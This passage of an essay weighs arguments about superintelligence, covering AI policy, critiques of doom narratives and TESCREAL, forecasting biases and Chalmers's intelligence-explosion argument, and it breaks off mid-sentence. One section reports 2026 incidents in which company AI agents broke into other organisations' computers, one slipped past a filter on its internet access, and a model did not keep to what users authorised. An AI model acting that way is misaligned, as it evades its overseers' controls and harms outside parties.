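3. In May 2023 Altman warned a Senate committee about the dangers of AGI. He proposed that the government license models above a certain level of capability.
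4. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was probably more than anyone had yet used.
5. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he signed another, which said that the United States must "act decisively" to keep its lead in AI.

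By the fourth stage, a trend that researchers had plotted on a graph had become a legal trigger. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) object in *The Stories We Govern By* that the trigger treats the scale of computation as a measure of danger and neglects what happens after people start using a system. They also admit that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. Officials may have chosen computing power simply because it is one of the few things about a model that anyone can measure before the model exists. Biden's order also lasted only fifteen months, so this picture of the future was less stable than the theory suggests.

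Oldenburg and Papyshev's main study compares three manifestos, one from each of three camps that disagree about AI. They ask what future each text describes, whose interests it puts first, what expectations it expresses about science, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

| Text | What it predicts | Who should steer |
|---|---|---|
| *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works | Superintelligence will wipe out humanity unless governments intervene | Governments acting together, with a global "off switch" for AI development |
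| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen | Technology will bring abundance unless regulators obstruct it | Entrepreneurs and markets |
| A research philosophy (2022) by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms | Technology will deepen existing inequality unless people resist | The communities that it harms, who may refuse to have it built |

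They conclude that all three camps are determinists. This uses the word too loosely, because every prediction in the table includes an "unless". Nobody would call a doctor a fatalist for saying that a patient will die without surgery, because she is recommending the surgery.

The last column is more useful to critics because each text describes a future in which only the decision-makers its authors favour can help. Long public consultation is too slow if extinction is near and unnecessary if markets solve everything. People who accept either picture have therefore accepted much of its politics before anyone argues for it. One text from each camp is a small sample, but readers can check other manifestos for the same pattern.

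Belsunces Gonçalves applies a similar suspicion to Worldcoin, another business that Altman helped to found. It offers people a way to prove their identity and take part in the economy in an age of AI, so Altman is selling a remedy for a problem that his own AI company helps to create. His proposal for licences attracted the same criticism, because a large company can afford the paperwork and a new competitor may not. If so, OpenAI should welcome strict rules, but its record is mixed. It lobbied for changes to the European Union's AI Act in 2022 and publicly opposed a Californian safety bill in 2024. This record is poor evidence that OpenAI wants heavy regulation in order to crush its rivals, though it is quite consistent with a company that wants to choose the rules.

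### Whether extinction crowds out everything else

*Big bang, low bar* reports that in June 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Like Nordmann, they worried about attention, which talk of extinction could draw away from biased hiring software, fake pornography and lost jobs. Some critics add that this suits AI companies, which have to answer for present harms and would rather discuss hypothetical ones.

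Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human survival, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

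Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If stories about extinction distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between these two groups.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
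| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many would produce some false positives by chance, so these p-values are corrected for this.

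Only one result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, but the difference narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and did not recur in the larger third study. The headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

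*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, published on *LessWrong*, stated the finding more strongly, concluding that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better, because the participants were volunteers from an online panel who read a few headlines once, whereas the public has been reading such headlines for years. Participants could also give every risk a ten, without having to choose between them.

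Governments have limited money and time, so what they devote to one risk from AI is unavailable for another. An official with money for twenty researchers must decide what they will study, and a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on rogue superintelligence can't spend it on software used in hiring. A study of whether worry about extinction distracts governments would have to compare spending, staff and laws before and after officials became worried.

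Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, largely because of concern about the most advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. That looks like the displacement that critics feared, although ministers justified the change by citing crime and national security more than extinction. The European Union's AI Act, however, addresses both concerns. It imposes duties on companies that use AI in hiring or lending, and separate duties on the makers of the most powerful general models.

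Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to distract the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of them work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed but little reason to understate the effect of extinction warnings. If they are right, critics should look for distraction among officials and donors rather than the public.

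### The seven letters of TESCREAL

The claim about human hierarchy comes mainly from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres, who spent years in the movements they criticise. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) they argue that the race to build AGI grew out of seven overlapping movements. Torres explains what the letters of "TESCREAL" stand for in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig.

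- **Transhumanism** aims to redesign people by means of technology.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised form of modern transhumanism, in the late 1980s and 1990s, and valued "perpetual progress".
- **Singularitarianism** expects the singularity to bring about a far better world.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, expects people to merge with machines and spread through the universe.
- **Rationalism** here means the community around the forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason better.
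- **Effective altruism** uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good.
- **Longtermism** gives priority to the distant future, because most of the people who will ever live may live then.

Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits, but thinks profit alone does not explain why AGI became the goal. For Torres, the rest of the explanation is a vision in which superintelligence makes people immortal and fills the universe with their descendants.

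Critics who trace the idea of the singularity back to eugenics do so through transhumanism. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve human heredity by controlling who had children, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people for this purpose. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Later transhumanists rejected compulsion but hoped that parents would use genetic technology to have healthier and cleverer children, which philosophers call liberal eugenics. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement, a transhumanist group, before they became known for their work on superintelligence.

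According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, the old eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The strongest evidence concerns Bostrom, who claimed in a 1990s email to the Extropian mailing list that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. When Torres found the email in 2023, Bostrom apologised for the slur but, according to Torres, did not retract the claim. Torres also quotes a passage in which Bostrom worries that if clever people have fewer children, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

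The email is damning about Bostrom, but the passage about fertility is weaker evidence than it looks. In that passage, he went on to say that IQ scores had been rising for decades, and that natural selection was too slow for the problem to matter before other developments overtook it. He says he is not a eugenicist because he opposes state compulsion. Center for Genetics and Society's *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* replies that he still holds eugenic beliefs about the heritability and measurement of intelligence. But someone can believe that intelligence is partly inherited without holding the beliefs that made eugenics cruel, which are that less intelligent people are worth less and that they should be discouraged from having children.

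To pass Blumenberg's test for inheritance, critics have to name something that the builders of AGI took over unchanged from the eugenicists. The best candidate is the habit of ranking people by a single inherited quantity, which appears plainly in Bostrom's email. Good's argument does not include it, because he compares machines with people and never ranks people against one another. Most engineers at AI companies have probably never read Huxley. Globaia similarly concedes in its notes on the paper that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

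Another of Torres's complaints is about longtermist arithmetic. Bostrom considered a 1 percent chance that the future could contain 10⁵² lives. Someone who lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰, then saves on average

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives,

while only about eight billion people are alive now. Torres thinks such sums make the suffering of poor people look trivial. That is a serious worry, but the sums give every life the same weight, which no eugenicist would have accepted. They are better evidence for the claim about distraction, since a person who trusts them will always find something more important than today's poverty.

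In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, replied with Eli Sennesh to the case that Gebru and Torres had made in talks and articles. Hughes and Sennesh say that the label lumps together philosophies that contradict each other, much as conspiracy theorists find one hidden plan behind unrelated events. Many Extropians, for instance, wanted as little government as possible, whereas Hughes wants public health systems to make enhancement available to everyone. Andreessen, who once called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, wants AI to advance as fast as possible, while Yudkowsky has said that governments should be willing to bomb data centres to prevent it. Hughes and Sennesh also point out that socialists have long hoped that technology will free people.

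Torres answers that effective altruists and accelerationists disagree about how to reach a future they both want, and describes their visions of it as "more or less identical". Catholics and Protestants fought wars while agreeing about heaven, so disagreement alone does not show that the bundle is imaginary, but it does limit what the bundle can explain. If the same beliefs lead Andreessen to favor acceleration and Yudkowsky to call for a ban, something else must explain the difference, and money is an obvious candidate in Andreessen's case.

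The label is also very broad. Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. A nurse who gives a tenth of her income to malaria charities on an effective altruist's advice, and who thinks future generations matter a great deal, would qualify. It would be absurd to suspect her of eugenics, so critics need to show what a particular person believes before using the label against them.

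### What companies do when it costs them

Companies can make claims about superintelligence at little cost, so the claims cannot show whether the companies believe them. Decisions that cost them money are better evidence. OpenAI had an early reputation for gestures that cost it little. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying it was too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI had little revenue to lose, and it released the full model that November.

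If the story is only marketing, companies will mention danger when doing so attracts investors or goodwill, but they won't give up sales because of it, and they will abandon their promises once keeping them becomes expensive. If their leaders are sincere, they will sometimes give up sales, though they might refuse to stop alone for fear that a less careful rival would take the lead. A company might also give up sales out of ordinary prudence, without believing the story, just as a carmaker recalls cars with bad brakes because it fears lawsuits and lost customers.

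OpenAI made several expensive safety decisions in 2026. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026)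 said that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised.

These decisions are strong evidence against the crude view that AI companies never give up anything for safety, because delaying a flagship model loses sales and gives competitors an opening. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders believe superintelligence is coming, because a prudent company would make the same decisions without that belief. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's computers, and an agent that ignores its instructions is a defective product whatever its makers think about the singularity.

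Some critics will say that the pauses were advertising too, since only a very powerful model would need them. Reuters reported on 29 September, the day after the news about the shelved release, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors were evidently not frightened away, though the company must have begun preparing such a deal before that week. But critics who count both a launch and a cancelled launch as marketing are no longer predicting anything, and they ought to say in advance what a company would do if it meant what it said.

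Anthropic's record seems at first to support the critics. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which helped give it a reputation as the careful company. It dropped the promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This sequence fits what the marketing explanation predicts. Anthropic gained goodwill from the promise while it was unlikely to have to pause, then withdrew the promise as its models became more dangerous.

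The race between companies explains the change equally well. If Anthropic's leaders believe that superintelligence is near and that their rivals are less careful, they may think pausing alone is more dangerous than continuing. The company did halt outside tests of its models' hacking abilities that summer, and it paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Like OpenAI, it acted after its models had broken into other organisations' computers, so prudence could again be the reason.

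A bill to slow every company equally would be a better test of these explanations. Leaders who don't pause only because they fear their rivals should support it, since it would remove that reason. Those who care mainly about sales should praise the idea but lobby against the bill. Amodei has asked for such limits, so when a legislature proposes them, his critics can check whether Anthropic lobbies for or against them.

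## Whether the character of believers is evidence against a belief

Commercial motives are one reason to distrust people who predict superintelligence. Maciej Cegłowski, the programmer who likened believers to a UFO cult, thinks their whole manner should also put listeners on guard. He argued this in "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016 and published on Idle Words.

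### A cult with a good argument

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine strangers in funny robes at the front door, who say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. After an hour of questions, their case seems airtight. But they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Someone who takes the inside view judges them by their arguments and joins, while someone who takes the outside view sees a cult and shuts the door, even if she cannot find a flaw in their case. The visitors will also have a brilliant argument for ignoring her instincts, but Cegłowski says that this argument also belongs to the inside view.

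Forecasters usually take the outside view by asking how similar claims have turned out. Cegłowski also includes the form and context of a belief, such as how its believers dress and talk. If earlier UFO cults announced landings that never happened, that is direct evidence about the next announcement, but the believers' robes are evidence only if people who wear robes are wrong more often than other people.

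The talk's opening example favours the inside view. In 1945 someone asked whether the first atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire by starting a self-sustaining reaction between nitrogen nuclei. Physicists at Los Alamos analysed the question and found a satisfactory margin of safety. An observer who studied only their manner would have seen clever people worrying about the end of the world, but could not have learned whether the reaction was possible. Cegłowski says the physicists could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. He thinks the study of the mind is about as advanced as alchemy was in the seventeenth century. If so, nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI.

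He first offers eleven arguments about the content of the belief. How well the technical ones have held up is a separate question. He then gives ten outside arguments, which he introduces by asking what kind of person the belief turns someone into.

| Outside argument | Cegłowski's complaint | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Believers multiply trillions of future lives by tiny probabilities, and conclude that nothing else is worth working on | Effects |
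| Megalomania | Clever people feel entitled to take over the world before a machine does | Effects |
| Transhuman voodoo | The belief brings others with it, such as nanotechnology, resurrection and the conquest of the galaxy | Truth |
| Religion 2.0 | The machine has the attributes of God, so even atheists get the comforts of faith | Truth |
| Comic book ethics | Rich men think they are Batman, and nobody wants to be Robin | Effects |
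| Simulation fever | Believers come to suspect that they live in a computer simulation | Both |
| Data hunger | People who think that data leads to AI want to record everyone | Effects |
| String theory for programmers | Believers trust long chains of reasoning that no experiment can check | Truth |
| Incentivizing crazy | Enthusiasts give each other more credit for more outlandish ideas | Truth |
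| AI cosplay | Believers behave like the scheming machine they imagine | Effects |

### Harmful beliefs and false ones

Cegłowski considers AI cosplay, in which believers act like the machine they imagine, the most harmful. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six skills a machine would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski says that believers in Silicon Valley seem to use the list as a guide to their own conduct. His favourite example is Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had assigned teams to reinvent cities. He compares such people to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who scare themselves with their own shadows on the tent.

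Even if these criticisms of believers are accurate, they don't make superintelligence less likely. They might make it more likely, since ambitious people with money may be able to build it. A belief's effects matter to someone deciding whether to spread it or whom to put in charge, but true beliefs can also have bad effects. An accurate report that a bank is in trouble, for example, may start a run that ruins its customers. Cegłowski nevertheless says that the unpleasantness of "AI alarmism" should make people hesitate to take it seriously, but he gives no reason to think that a harmful belief is more likely to be false.

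He comes closest to explaining why believers' character should count against the belief when he complains of their grandiosity. He recalls that under communism, people heard the same argument about saving the future as an excuse for why everything was broken. If promises of a transformed world have usually been false, and leaders have usually used them to excuse present misery, the record of such promises is evidence about the next one.

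Matthew Graves replied point by point in MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. He agrees that it is wrong to treat people as pawns, but doubts that people who work on AI safety do so more than other programmers. He says nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on how much they admired the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. He also sees no link between wanting more data and worrying about AI. That seems right about people who only warn of the danger, but Cegłowski's complaint does apply to companies that train the models.

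On grandiosity, Graves concedes that any claim that we live at a pivotal moment should start with a low probability. But such moments have occurred, as when people invented agriculture, so enough evidence should overcome the doubt.

Superintelligence doesn't guarantee the resurrection of the dead, so someone who gives resurrection one chance in a thousand can consistently give superintelligence a higher probability. If it did guarantee resurrection, it could be no more probable than resurrection. Graves points out that beliefs can cluster and still be separate, so a person can think that AI is dangerous and that molecular nanotechnology will never work. He is an example himself, since he finds the simulation hypothesis deeply questionable. Religion 2.0 relies on resemblance, and rejecting a claim for that reason alone risks the genetic fallacy.

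Cegłowski's arguments about string theory and incentives are stronger, because they describe how a false belief could survive among intelligent people. If nobody can run an experiment and the boldest speaker wins the most respect, errors will accumulate. Graves calls the difficulty of testing predictions "a huge problem" and says MIRI tries to state its ideas precisely enough for others to show where they are wrong. Precision helps critics find mistakes in logic, but it can't show that the premises describe real machines. Graves also says researchers engage more with Bostrom than with Kurzweil because Bostrom reasons more carefully, which is some evidence that they don't reward outlandishness.

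### When surface signs stop counting

Graves accepts that looking like a crank is evidence against a person's claim, but he argues that this evidence adds little once the listener has examined the person's argument.

Suppose a listener gives a movement's claim a 20 percent chance of being true before she meets any members. Suppose also that cult-like traits appear in 50 percent of movements whose claims are true and 80 percent of those whose claims are false. She meets the members and notices the traits. By Bayes' rule, the probability is now

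(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.74 ≈ 13.5%.

The drop is modest because, on these numbers, half of the true movements look odd as well.

Now suppose that 80 percent of the true movements have a good argument, and so do 20 percent of the false ones. Suppose too that the traits depend only on the quality of the argument. They appear in 40 percent of movements with good arguments and 90 percent of movements with bad ones, perhaps because people with bad arguments need other ways to hold a group together. The traits then appear in 50 percent of true movements and 80 percent of false ones, as before. Among 1,000 such movements, the listener would find the following:

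| Movement | Claim true | Claim false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good argument, cult-like traits | 64 | 64 | 50% |
| Good argument, no such traits | 96 | 96 | 50% |
| Bad argument, cult-like traits | 36 | 576 | 6% |
| Bad argument, no such traits | 4 | 64 | 6% |

If she knows only that a movement has the traits, the chance that its claim is true is again 13.5 percent (100 of 740). Once she knows that the argument is good, the chance is 50 percent whether or not the movement has the traits.

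Statisticians say the argument "screens off" the traits. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* uses the example of a pavement that a sprinkler makes slippery. The time of day helps someone guess whether the pavement is slippery, but only because it affects whether the sprinkler is on. If she already knows the sprinkler is on, she learns nothing more about the pavement from knowing that it is night. Yudkowsky applies this to experts, whose opinion adds little for someone who fully knows their arguments. A commenter objected that the same words, rearranged, would show that authority screens off evidence. But the relation isn't symmetrical, because experts normally believe a claim because of the arguments, while their belief doesn't make the arguments good.

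According to *Screening off*, arguments may not screen off the experts' belief if that belief is connected with the truth in some other way. The same applies to cult-like traits. A group that punishes doubters may also hide a failed experiment. Its behaviour is then evidence about the facts its argument relies on, so a listener who has checked only the logic should still consider it.

Graves distrusts outside arguments more than is justified. He says that people can mock a clown who says "2+2=4" as easily as one who says "2+2=5", but a proof that the claim implies 0=1 works only against the second. This assumes that people who are right look ridiculous as often as people who are wrong. If cult-like traits are more common among people who are wrong, they are weak evidence against a belief. Nobody seems to have measured how common they are in either group, so how much weight they deserve is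 a guess.

His other examples are people who would have looked deluded but were right. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, the outside view would have counted against him as much as against anyone else. Cegłowski could answer that a person who bet against every would-be aviator would have won nearly every time. Graves replies that when experiments carry little risk, people can safely disbelieve every "first" until someone demonstrates it, but they can't wait for a demonstration that might kill them. This is a good reason to examine a strange warning before rejecting it, but not a reason to believe it.

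### Listeners who cannot judge the argument

A listener can use the table only if she can tell a good argument from a bad one. If both sound equally convincing to her, being convinced is not evidence for the claim, and her estimate should stay at 13.5 percent.

Most people can tell good arguments from bad ones, but not reliably. Suppose a listener always recognises a good argument but also falls for half of the bad ones. Among the movements that convince her, 82 of the 434 with cult-like traits are right (19 percent), compared with 98 of the 226 without them (43 percent). Even after hearing the whole argument, she should therefore be less than half as confident in a movement with these traits as in one without them.

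Cegłowski doubts his own judgement. When he lived in Vermont, he used to drive home through the forest at night, listening to a radio host interview conspiracy theorists, and would sometimes pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He says AI scenarios give him the same feeling. To explain why he resists it, he borrows the term "epistemic learned helplessness" from Scott Alexander, who set out the idea in a 2013 essay later republished on Slate Star Codex as *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*.

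As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrote ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks. Each seemed to prove his case, but they contradicted each other, since Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Because all of these arguments convinced him and at least some had to be false, he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say and ignores clever arguments to the contrary.

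This is sensible, but Alexander limits it to fields he knows little about and where arguments are notoriously deceptive. He also sees a drawback, because only people who still take strange arguments seriously can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

His rule doesn't clearly support Cegłowski's conclusion about AI either. Under the rule, someone who can't judge the arguments should defer to recognised experts. By 2017 Graves could name Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and eight other established researchers as a sign that the idea looked respectable, so anyone following the rule would have had to take it fairly seriously.

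Such lists deserve some suspicion, however. People who find the first step of a long argument weak usually stop listening, and others drop out at later steps. Those who know the whole argument will therefore be mostly believers, even if most people would reject it after hearing it all. Sceptics also tend to drop out at different steps, each of which most people accept, so every objection looks eccentric to insiders. Selection also affects who becomes an expert. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, says that optimists about AI are probably more likely to enter the field, and guesses that this makes the median forecast earlier by less than a few decades.

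An outsider who trusts track records over experts has to decide which record applies. In the comments on Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), one reader grouped human-level AI with the Second Coming and the flying car, as predictions that stay decades away. Another called this "reference class tennis", in which people pick whichever class gives the answer they already expect. The first reader defended the choice by saying that predictions about spaceflight had slowly converged in the 1940s and 1950s as rockets improved, while predictions about AI had not. This is a fair way to choose a class, because anyone can later check whether AI forecasts have begun to converge. Other readers suggested comparing AI with nuclear fusion, which has remained thirty to fifty years away, or with promises of abundance that came true, such as electricity and artificial fertiliser.

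### Whether forecasters predict their own rescue

Cegłowski lists four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal: medical nanotechnology, brain scans, reconstruction from other people's memories, and backups kept by whoever runs the simulation. If a wish to avoid death motivates believers, they should expect superintelligence to arrive in time to save them. Researchers can test this by checking the dates believers predict.

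Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab thought her colleagues expected to upload their minds within their own lifetimes. For a talk in 1993, she compared the dates they predicted with the years in which they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks wrote that the two matched in every case, but Maes didn't keep the data. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) collects predictions of the singularity and proposes a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most of the favourable predictions about technology fall within the predictor's lifetime.

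If every forecaster lived to 100, the predicted singularity would come before the forecaster's death in half of Kelly's cases, not most of them. This count depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity, so his forecast supports the law if people live to 100 and contradicts it if they die at 80.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, ran a larger test. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median expert in a survey. For 55 predictions, he and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. If people expect AI at the very end of their lives, the predicted date should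 be close to the estimated date of death. The two were within five years of each other in only 12 cases, or 22 percent.

Armstrong and Sotala took this as evidence against the law, but they didn't calculate how many cases would fall within five years by chance. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a better test on a later version of the data. If everyone expected AI just before dying at about 80, a thirty-year-old would predict it in about fifty years and a seventy-year-old in about ten, so the forecast wait would shorten steadily with age. In the data, the correlation between age and forecast wait was −0.017, practically zero.

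Forecasters might still expect AI within their lifetimes, even if they don't place it near the end. The comments on Armstrong's post include a count that assumes everyone lives to 80, in which 31 of 65 predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime. Counting only each person's earliest prediction, the figure was 19 of 46, so most of these people predicted that human-level AI would arrive after their deaths.

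The 2012 paper did make a serious mistake elsewhere, reporting that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this comparison probably relied on a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was wrong. The lifespan test didn't use that column. When Armstrong compared the groups again, 54 percent of predictions by AGI researchers placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. Wishful thinking could explain the difference, but people who expect AGI soon also have more reason to work on it.

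The tests also leave out the predictions Maes had in mind. AI Impacts notes that human-level AI wouldn't by itself save anyone from death. Uploading or a singularity might, so the law could still hold for predictions of those. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Wishful thinking would produce that pattern, and people who expect AI to arrive soon and kill them would weaken it.

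## The technical case against an intelligence explosion

To show that a machine could not improve itself quickly, critics have to find a false or doubtful premise in the argument that it could. A forecaster's age or motives cannot settle the question. The premises are easier to examine in Chalmers's (2010) version of the argument, in *The Singularity*, because he writes them out.

### Chalmers's three premises

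Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He uses "AI++" for superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
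3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line carries his proviso "absent defeaters", which allows for disasters and for people deciding against it.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. A critic can answer that something non-mechanical in the brain affects behaviour, but Chalmers sees little evidence of this.

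The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they have no obvious way to improve the method so that it produces geniuses. Simulating brains has the same drawback, because making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Programs that learn from data are more promising, since developers can improve the learning method or train the program for longer.

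The third premise restates Good's loop, and most of the technical dispute is about it. Chalmers supports it with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that when a system's intelligence rises, its skill at designing other intelligent systems rises in proportion. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build another that is 10 percent more intelligent again, and after 49 such steps intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. But suppose the gains halve each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total is then

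1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

so even an endless series of machines would never get more than about 21 percent beyond its human designers.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expects a 10 percent gain in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. He gives the example of Turing, whose ability to design machines differed relatively little from an average person's, yet who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The thesis also only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence. He thinks an intelligence explosion is most likely to be prevented because people, or the machines themselves, won't want to continue.

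### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the first premise in an October 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They wanted to refute Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument roughly as follows.

1. Human-level AI requires the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
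3. They won't understand the brain by 2045, because of a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about it, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.
4. They won't duplicate one either, because a scan doesn't show how the scanned parts behave.
5. They won't build an equivalent from scratch, because AI research is not accelerating exponentially and meets the same brake.

AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves give too little evidence about the speed of research. Without some measure of how far researchers have come and how far they have to go, nobody can infer from slow progress that they will miss a particular date.

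Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he had adapted. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied more usefully that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this reply in the fourth step, but it works better against the fifth. Developers who train a program on data choose the training procedure but need not know how the finished program arrives at its answers. The complexity brake therefore slows them only where they need to understand what they are building.

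Even if Allen and Greaves were right to doubt that the singularity will arrive by 2045, Chalmers's first premise could still be true, because he allowed centuries for human-level AI. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. The complexity brake could be a stronger objection to his third premise, if machines that study their own designs also find each level harder than the last.

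### Whether a mind can improve itself alone

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thinks intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a particular kind of problem, so a machine could not become vastly more intelligent by tuning its own program. He accepts that systems improve themselves, and calls this "absolutely a real thing" in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*. In another clip, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says that the idea of an explosion rests on an implicit definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

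One of his supports is the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when its results are averaged over all possible problems. Chollet concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replies with an example about coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance works well for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession starts from ignorance and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a chance of

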